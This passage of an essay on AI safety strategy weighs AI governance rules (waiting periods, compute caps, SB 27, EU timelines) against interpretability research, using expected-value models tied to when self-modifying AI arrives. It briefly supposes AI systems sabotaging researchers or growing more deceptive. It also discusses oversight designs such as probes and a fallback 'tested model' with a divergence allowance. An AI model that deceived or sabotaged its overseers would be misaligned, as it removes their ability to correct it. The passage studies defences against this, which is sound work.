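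Critics who fear an AI catastrophe think such delays are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that delaying each of six more generations of Claude by 14 days adds up to 84 days. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want a different kind of limit, one that evolves and caps how smart superintelligence can get. It would not depend on how a company built its model, but regulators would need a reliable way to measure intelligence beyond the human level.

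#### California's SB 27

California's SB 27, which state senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026, shows how hard it is to say when a waiting period should start. The bill would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on leading-edge AI research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. From April 2027, it would cap their research computing and impose a waiting period. It doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait.

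The wait would restart whenever a model's weights changed, so a model that updated its weights every night could never do AI research, however small the updates. An agent could rewrite its own software without restarting the wait, as long as its weights stayed fixed. Amodei's version could miss gradual improvement, because a model that got slightly better every night might never count as "significantly" more capable than the day before.

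Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill, and they advised one of its sponsors. Their main worry is that it exempts models trained with 10²⁵ operations or fewer. They think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a new model below this limit to beat the older, larger models allowed after a wait of several months. Whether it could depends on how large the older models are. At METR's assumed fivefold improvement a year, a new model would need about 17 months of progress to match an older one that used ten times as much computation. Matching it within nine months would require more than a 20-fold improvement a year. AI that speeds up algorithm research would widen the loophole, even if it is small today.

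Companies could also let start-ups use their newest models for the research and then buy the results. For these reasons, a waiting period probably works best together with a cap on computing. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) also favours combining them, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect later.

### Regulatory capture

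One objection is that large companies would shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

A high spending threshold partly addresses this objection, since a start-up that spends $50 million a year would have no new duties. A waiting period would also hurt the company with the strongest model the most, because its competitors would have time to catch up.

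The objection is more convincing when the industry writes the detailed rules. The US executive branch is considering an industry body for AI that would write and enforce legally binding rules. Lawfare argues that supervision by a government agency and appeals to the federal courts could keep such a body accountable. But without its own experts, the agency would have to rely on the companies to explain what their models can do.

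### Competition between countries and between US states

Another objection is that a country that slows down will fall behind its rivals. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main US advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power for AI, not a lead of a few months in research.

Simple arithmetic supports this, within limits. With nine times China's computing power, US companies that all kept to a 15% cap would together use the equivalent of 135% of China's total for capabilities research. If China put 64% of its total into that research, it would use less than half as much. But if four equal US companies worked separately while China pooled its chips, each company would have only about 34% of China's total to use. The US advantage also depends on export controls, and it would shrink if Chinese companies found much more efficient algorithms.

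Lifland and colleagues add that slower US progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker US models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This could gain some time, but Lifland doesn't think the US lead is nearly long enough for the slowdown he wants, which would require an agreement with China.

An agreement would need verification. Koonin (2026) argues that verification is fundamentally different for AI than for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. Field believes countries could verify limits on large AI projects, but says the necessary equipment and systems don't yet exist at scale. A US law could let auditors into American companies long before anyone could check a Chinese data centre in the same way.

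In the United States, the federal government and the states disagree about who should make the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a leading developer's plan to turn state safety laws such as SB 53 into national law and then prevent states from adding their own. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. His approach would make it easier to fix a weak federal rule, but companies might have to meet several definitions of the same thing.

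### Open-weight models

Rules on developers are much less effective once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can then let the model learn from new material, or let it rewrite the software around it, without spending $1 billion. Most of the rules above would not cover an accounting firm or a criminal group that retrained such a model every night.

A law can still require a domestic company to run tests and add safeguards before it publishes a model's weights, but it can't recall the copies afterwards and may not reach a foreign company at all. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend protections that don't depend on controlling AI, such as requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Such protections seem the most realistic response to weights that are already public, though they only work against dangers that someone has anticipated.

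### From proposal to force

Voluntary measures can start within weeks, but laws take much longer:

| Measure | Proposed | Takes effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | September 2026 | October 2026 | About a month |
| SB 27, if it passes | December 2026 | April 2027, with independent audits from October 2028 | 4 months, or 22 with audits |
| SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
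| EU duties on general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU duties on AI safety components in products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill introduced in February 2024 that California's governor vetoed that September. The process took almost two years, counted from the introduction of SB 1047 rather than SB 53.

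The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quoted Amodei's complaint that "policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly." At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks AI can complete grows tenfold in the year that SB 53 took to take effect. A law that accurately describes AI when it is drafted can therefore be out of date by the time it takes effect.

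Governments sometimes act faster without a new law. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of leading models, using criteria it hasn't specified. Acting this way can stop a dangerous model within days, but companies can't plan for rules they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply them fairly.

Lawmakers can also write laws that are easier to update. Amodei's proposal would let an agency lengthen the waiting period without going back to Congress. Under SB 53, which is less flexible, a state department must recommend each year from 2027 whether to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

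## How arrival dates change the value of each approach

Interpretability tools and governance rules both take time to build, and self-modifying AI might arrive before either is ready. One rough way to compare them is to multiply three numbers:

value = chance the work is ready in time × chance it still applies × benefit if it does.

"In time" means before the system arrives. Work "still applies" if it still works despite any changes by then, such as a new architecture or weights that keep updating.

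### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not forecasts. Suppose self-modifying AI has a 40% chance of arriving in one year, a 35% chance in four years and a 25% chance in ten. An interpretability programme takes five years and has a 50% chance of still applying. A set of rules takes two years and has an 80% chance of still applying.

The interpretability programme will be ready in time only if the system takes ten years to arrive, so its first two factors give 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The rules will be ready unless the system arrives in one year, so their first two factors give 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48. Interpretability would therefore have to be 3.84 times as beneficial as the rules to be worth as much.

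If every arrival comes two years later, the interpretability programme is ready in two of the three cases and the rules are ready in all three. This gives 0.30 for interpretability and 0.80 for the rules, and the break-even ratio falls to 2.67. The delay helps interpretability proportionally more, but the rules still gain more in total if both kinds of work are equally beneficial.

| Change to the example | Interpretability | Rules | Break-even ratio |
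|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.48 | 3.84 |
| Every arrival two years later | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.67 |
| Interpretability ready in three years | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1.60 |
| Rules ready in five years | 0.125 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| Interpretability 80% likely to still apply | 0.20 | 0.48 | 2.40 |
| Rules 50% likely to still apply | 0.125 | 0.30 | 2.40 |

The time each project takes matters most here, though the example exaggerates its importance by allowing only three arrival dates. The interpretability programme's value would not change if it finished in four and a half years, but would more than double if it finished in just under four.

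A smoother version gives the system the same chance *q* of arriving in each year, as long as it hasn't arrived already. The break-even ratio is then

(0.8 / 0.5) × 1 / (1 − q)³,

where 3 is the number of extra years that interpretability needs. With *q* at 25%, the ratio is 3.8, almost the same as before. At 10% it is 2.2, and at 50% it is 12.8. Someone who expects self-modifying AI very soon should therefore be much more reluctant to start slow projects, even if they think the results would carry over well.

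The third factor, the benefit, could outweigh the other two. Nobody has measured whether a finished interpretability programme would do four times as much good as a good law or a quarter as much.

### Useful results before the work is finished

In the model, a five-year programme has no value until it is complete, which is unfair to interpretability. Neel Nanda said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that probes are simple and boring but work. A probe that takes six months to build would be ready before all three arrival dates. With a 50% chance of still applying, it scores 0.50, slightly more than the rules. So the example is an argument only against slow interpretability research.

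Early tools could also help with models later than the ones they were built for. Nanda suggested that if researchers can be confident that one system isn't sabotaging them, they might be able to trust the next generation more. He wasn't sure, but if he is right, a crude probe on the model that builds the successor may be worth more than a better tool that arrives one generation later.

Rules can also be introduced in stages. Anthropic had outside evaluators working inside the company about a month after its chief executive proposed the idea, long before any law could have required it.

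The chance that work will still apply also depends on the arrival date. A system that arrives next year will probably resemble today's models, while one that arrives in ten years may not. Suppose interpretability results have an 80% chance of applying after one year, 60% after four and 30% after ten. The quick probe's score rises to about 0.61, but the five-year programme's falls to 0.075, because it finishes in time only in the ten-year case, when the technology has changed most. Researchers would reduce this loss by updating their tools as the technology changes.

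### Research done by AI

*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a strategy that relies heavily on AI to do safety research. If AI doubled the speed of interpretability research after the first year, the five-year programme would take three years. It would then finish before self-modifying AI arrived in the four-year case, and the break-even ratio would fall to 1.6.

But AI may speed up its own development as well. If that development also went twice as fast after the first year, the system would arrive after two and a half years instead of four, and the programme would be late again.

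There is some evidence that planned safety work can finish early. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards by 1 January 2027, at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October with an automated system, in less than three quarters of the time it had allowed. This is only one goal, though, and it had a clear standard for success.

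Leaving the work to AI is also riskier if the date is early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, predicts that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, people will have little time to use human-level AI under their control before superintelligence arrives. If automation comes later, the note predicts slower progress afterward and possibly a long period in which people can hire AIs to do safety research.

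### Where a year of work does the most good

A year of work may do more good in some futures than in others, a difference people in this field call leverage. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives the main reason to wait. People are "nearsighted" about the future, so someone who prepares for a distant danger may choose the wrong problem or method, or do work that others would have done anyway. Ord thought specific research done too early could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

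He also gave four reasons to start early. The sooner people correct a wrong course, acquire lasting skills and recruit others who will do more of the work, the better, and some research has to happen in sequence. The last reason helps explain why interpretability researchers can speed up only some of their work. Ten teams can train ten probes at once, but they can't study how a network combines its concepts until someone has found the concepts.

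When Ord wrote, the median expert in one survey expected human-level AI in 2040. Nearsightedness is much less of a problem if self-modifying AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, because researchers can already study closely related systems. It is still a serious problem if self-modifying AI arrives more than ten years from now.

#### Fewer people work on the early scenarios

If the system arrives early, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's contribution may count for more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. He compared work on AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with work on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now:

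value of soon work / value of later work = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S).

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work people will eventually do on it. The last fraction is upside down because Cotton-Barratt assumed that success depends on the logarithm of the total work. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so an extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much on the problem that gets less work.

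Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave Cotton-Barratt estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on early AI looked about three times as valuable as work on later AI, even though early AI seemed much less likely. But in a second model, where work today attracts more work later, the ratio was only 0.66. He concluded that both scenarios deserved attention, with perhaps a little more for the early one.

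The individual estimates varied so much that the lowest values for all three fractions give a ratio of 0.12 and the highest give 153. No one person necessarily held either extreme set of values, but the formula clearly can't settle much with inputs this varied. The categories are also dated, because Cotton-Barratt's "soon" ran until about 2035, a period that now includes most of the dates under discussion.

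#### What happens if the work succeeds

Forethought adds a factor that is easy to overlook, which is how well the future goes once people have avoided an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth less if a small group then seizes power anyway. One of its two estimators multiplied the chances of avoiding four problems: extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, leaders with bad values, and failures in how people reflect on and combine their values. For fully automated AI research by 2027 and by 2035, these are:

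2027: 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21

2035: 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.27.

On these numbers, avoiding a takeover is worth about 30% more in 2035 than in 2027. The other estimator got about 50%. Someone who could reduce the risk by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore need to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage this and should focus on early arrival. Donors should aim closer to 2035, because organisations need time to hire people and spend large sums well.

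Forethought stresses that these numbers are guesses and that its estimators might have reached a different ranking on another day. Its distinction between people and money is more useful than the numbers. An interpretability researcher at a leading company can start testing a new model tomorrow, while a donor who wants to create a new institute can't have much effect by next year.

#### How much is lost by getting the date wrong

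The timing of spending seems to matter most when AI is close. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* compares the best spending schedule in a mathematical model with spending at a constant rate. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best schedule does 39% better if the median arrival date is 2030, 15% better if it is 2040 and 12% better if it is 2050. For a hard problem, the gains are 12%, 6% and 2%. Strategies that work across many futures also involve spending faster. The model accounts poorly for research by other people, which matters more for the later dates.

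Ord has since argued, in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), that nobody should plan around one date. His median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years away. He had once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he saw only a one-in-five chance of AI arriving first, so a book would keep 80% of its value.

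With Ord's dates, the five-year interpretability programme would score 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the two-year rules would score between 0.72 and 0.80. The break-even ratio would be at most 2, about half the ratio in the worked example. Much of the disagreement about slow interpretability research therefore comes from disagreement about dates. Ord published his dates before METR's autumn study of Anthropic, which led several forecasters to expect AI research automation much sooner.

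Work will also still matter after self-modifying AI arrives. Ryan Greenblatt puts roughly 15% of the importance of future decisions about AI before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Suppose work is three times as effective before 2029 as in 2029–2036, because few people are doing it now, and a third as effective after 2036. Weighted by effectiveness, the four shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. That is a good reason to concentrate on the next few years, but more than half of the total still comes later.

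### Rules need measurements, and research needs time

Interpretability and governance can make each other more valuable, although the model treats them as rivals. Rules on the pace of AI development, for example, require ways to measure it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A limit on computing power would depend on the third. Interpretability could add a measure of whether the latest update made an AI system more willing to deceive people, which no one could learn from a log of chips and hours used.

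Rules can in turn give researchers time. Suppose the rules in the worked example delay the system by two years whenever they are ready and still apply. They come too late for the one-year arrival. But they have an 80% chance of turning the four-year arrival into a six-year one, which the interpretability programme would beat. The programme's chance of being ready rises from 25% to

25% + 0.8 × 35% = 53%,

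and its score rises from 0.125 to 0.265. The rules more than double its value, even though they do nothing in the most likely case.

A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months. That is too short to help the programme in the example at all, but a team with a smaller project could use the time to retrain its probes and properly investigate one suspicious model.

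The two kinds of work also require different skills. An expert in sparse autoencoders won't necessarily be good at drafting legislation. The break-even ratio is therefore a better guide for donors and people choosing a career than for people already working in either field.

### If the system arrives within two years

The case for governance is strong here because existing tools may all be inadequate, which would make extra time the most valuable thing anyone can provide. Mowshowitz writes that he hasn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. Paul Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. Most new laws would come too late, so companies and governments would have to rely on measures they can adopt within weeks, such as delays, embedded evaluators and existing legal powers.

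But developers may refuse to stop, and then someone will have to decide whether to trust a particular model to build the next one. Models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable, so the model's activations may be some of the best evidence available. Lindsey explains that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation drove the decision. Interpretability researchers can already work on these questions.

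Delaying self-modifying AI looks like the better use of money and political effort. Interpretability researchers who already have access to leading models can probably help most by staying where they are and using the simplest tools that work.

### If it arrives in about five years

Interpretability gains most from a modest delay in this period, because a research programme may finish just before or just after the system arrives. Researchers would have time to try their methods on several new architectures and to train new colleagues. They could also collect labelled examples of deception while models still write down much of their reasoning.

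Laws would have time to take effect, and lawmakers could correct them after seeing how companies responded. Engineers might also build the equipment countries would need to check each other's data centres.

On this timeline, neither interpretability nor governance has a clear advantage, and choosing only one would waste the most. A law that takes effect in 2029 could require tests that researchers start developing now. Without those tests, the law will probably rely on whatever companies already measure.

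### If it arrives after ten years or more

Basic interpretability research is most valuable if self-modifying AI arrives late. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will matter, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. A field that works only on problems likely to yield useful results in the next 18 months could miss the theory it needs most. But nobody knows which theory that is, and findings about transformers may be mainly of historical interest by 2040.

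Ord uses AI governance as an example of how much a new field can grow in that time. When he first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field, and Ord didn't know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Forethought also finds that work on problems other than takeover, such as preventing coups with the help of AI, probably has the most leverage if AI takes more than ten years to arrive, because the world is then more likely to survive long enough to benefit.

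But rules written for today's industry might not last that long. Forethought expects the United States and China to be about equally likely to lead if AI research isn't fully automated until 2045. A law aimed at three American companies would then miss much of the danger, but people who knew how to negotiate and verify an agreement would still be useful. Safety advocates also risk their reputations if they predict a catastrophe by 2028 and it doesn't happen, which could make it harder to get rules adopted later.

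### Keeping updates readable

Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027. Work that keeps a model's updates readable does well by both standards. Notes and skill files already exist, so this work can help immediately. It would also make later systems easier to inspect and regulate, because a bookkeeper, an interpretability researcher and a government auditor can all read the same file.

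The main aims are to store what a system learns in words where possible, and to let people undo any change. Several proposals try to achieve this without giving up too much performance:

1. Put the most sensitive lessons in the prompt. In prompt optimization, which Biddulph and Carroll introduced in 2026, a second model looks at examples of a system's work and their scores, then writes better instructions for it. The weights don't change. An accounting assistant could learn how to type faster queries through its weights, but any new rule about what to tell the tax office would have to appear in its instructions.
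2. Keep the tested version in charge. A developer could run the updated model alongside the last version that passed its safety tests, and switch back to the tested one when the two have disagreed too much.
3. Let the updated model give only advice. It would write a short summary of what it had learned, and the tested version would do the actual work with that summary in view.
4. Test how a system changes over time. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose putting a learning system through months of simulated use and training a second model to predict how its behaviour will develop. If the predictions started to fail, the developer could pause the learning.

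The second proposal needs a measure of disagreement. One candidate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p · ln(p / q),

where p is the probability that the updated model gives to each possible next token and q is the probability that the tested model gives it. Suppose the assistant has to label an expense "private" or "business". The updated model gives "private" a probability of 90% and the tested one gives it 30%, so D is about 0.79. With a total allowance of 5, the updated model could disagree this strongly six times in one job before the tested version took over. It would lose nothing where the two agreed, so it could save its allowance for the cases where its new knowledge matters. But one bad payment may be enough to do serious harm, and a small disagreement about a single word could cause it.

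All four ideas have weaknesses. Prompt optimization doesn't yet match ordinary reinforcement learning, and one prompt can't hold everything a system needs to know. A short summary may leave out the reason for a rule. Long simulations may be unreliable because a tiny difference in a system's early inputs could lead to very different behaviour months later.

The biggest doubt is whether readable learning can compete. In an informal Twitter poll, most respondents expected the first AI that could take over an office worker's job to learn through text files. Steven Byrnes argues that open-ended learning is impossible without changing the weights. Both could be right, since an assistant might do most office jobs without open-ended learning. Readable memory might then be good enough to sell for a long time.

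Making continual learning safer may also make it arrive sooner, because a method that customers and regulators trust is easier to sell. Similarly, reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models safe enough for the public to use, and probably sped up the race to build stronger ones. The smoother version of the model gives a rough estimate of the harm from earlier arrival. If the system has a 25% chance of arriving each year, bringing every date forward by one year cuts by a quarter the chance that any unfinished safety work will be ready in time. To make up for that, readable updates would have to raise the chance that the work still applies by a third, for example from 50% to 67%.
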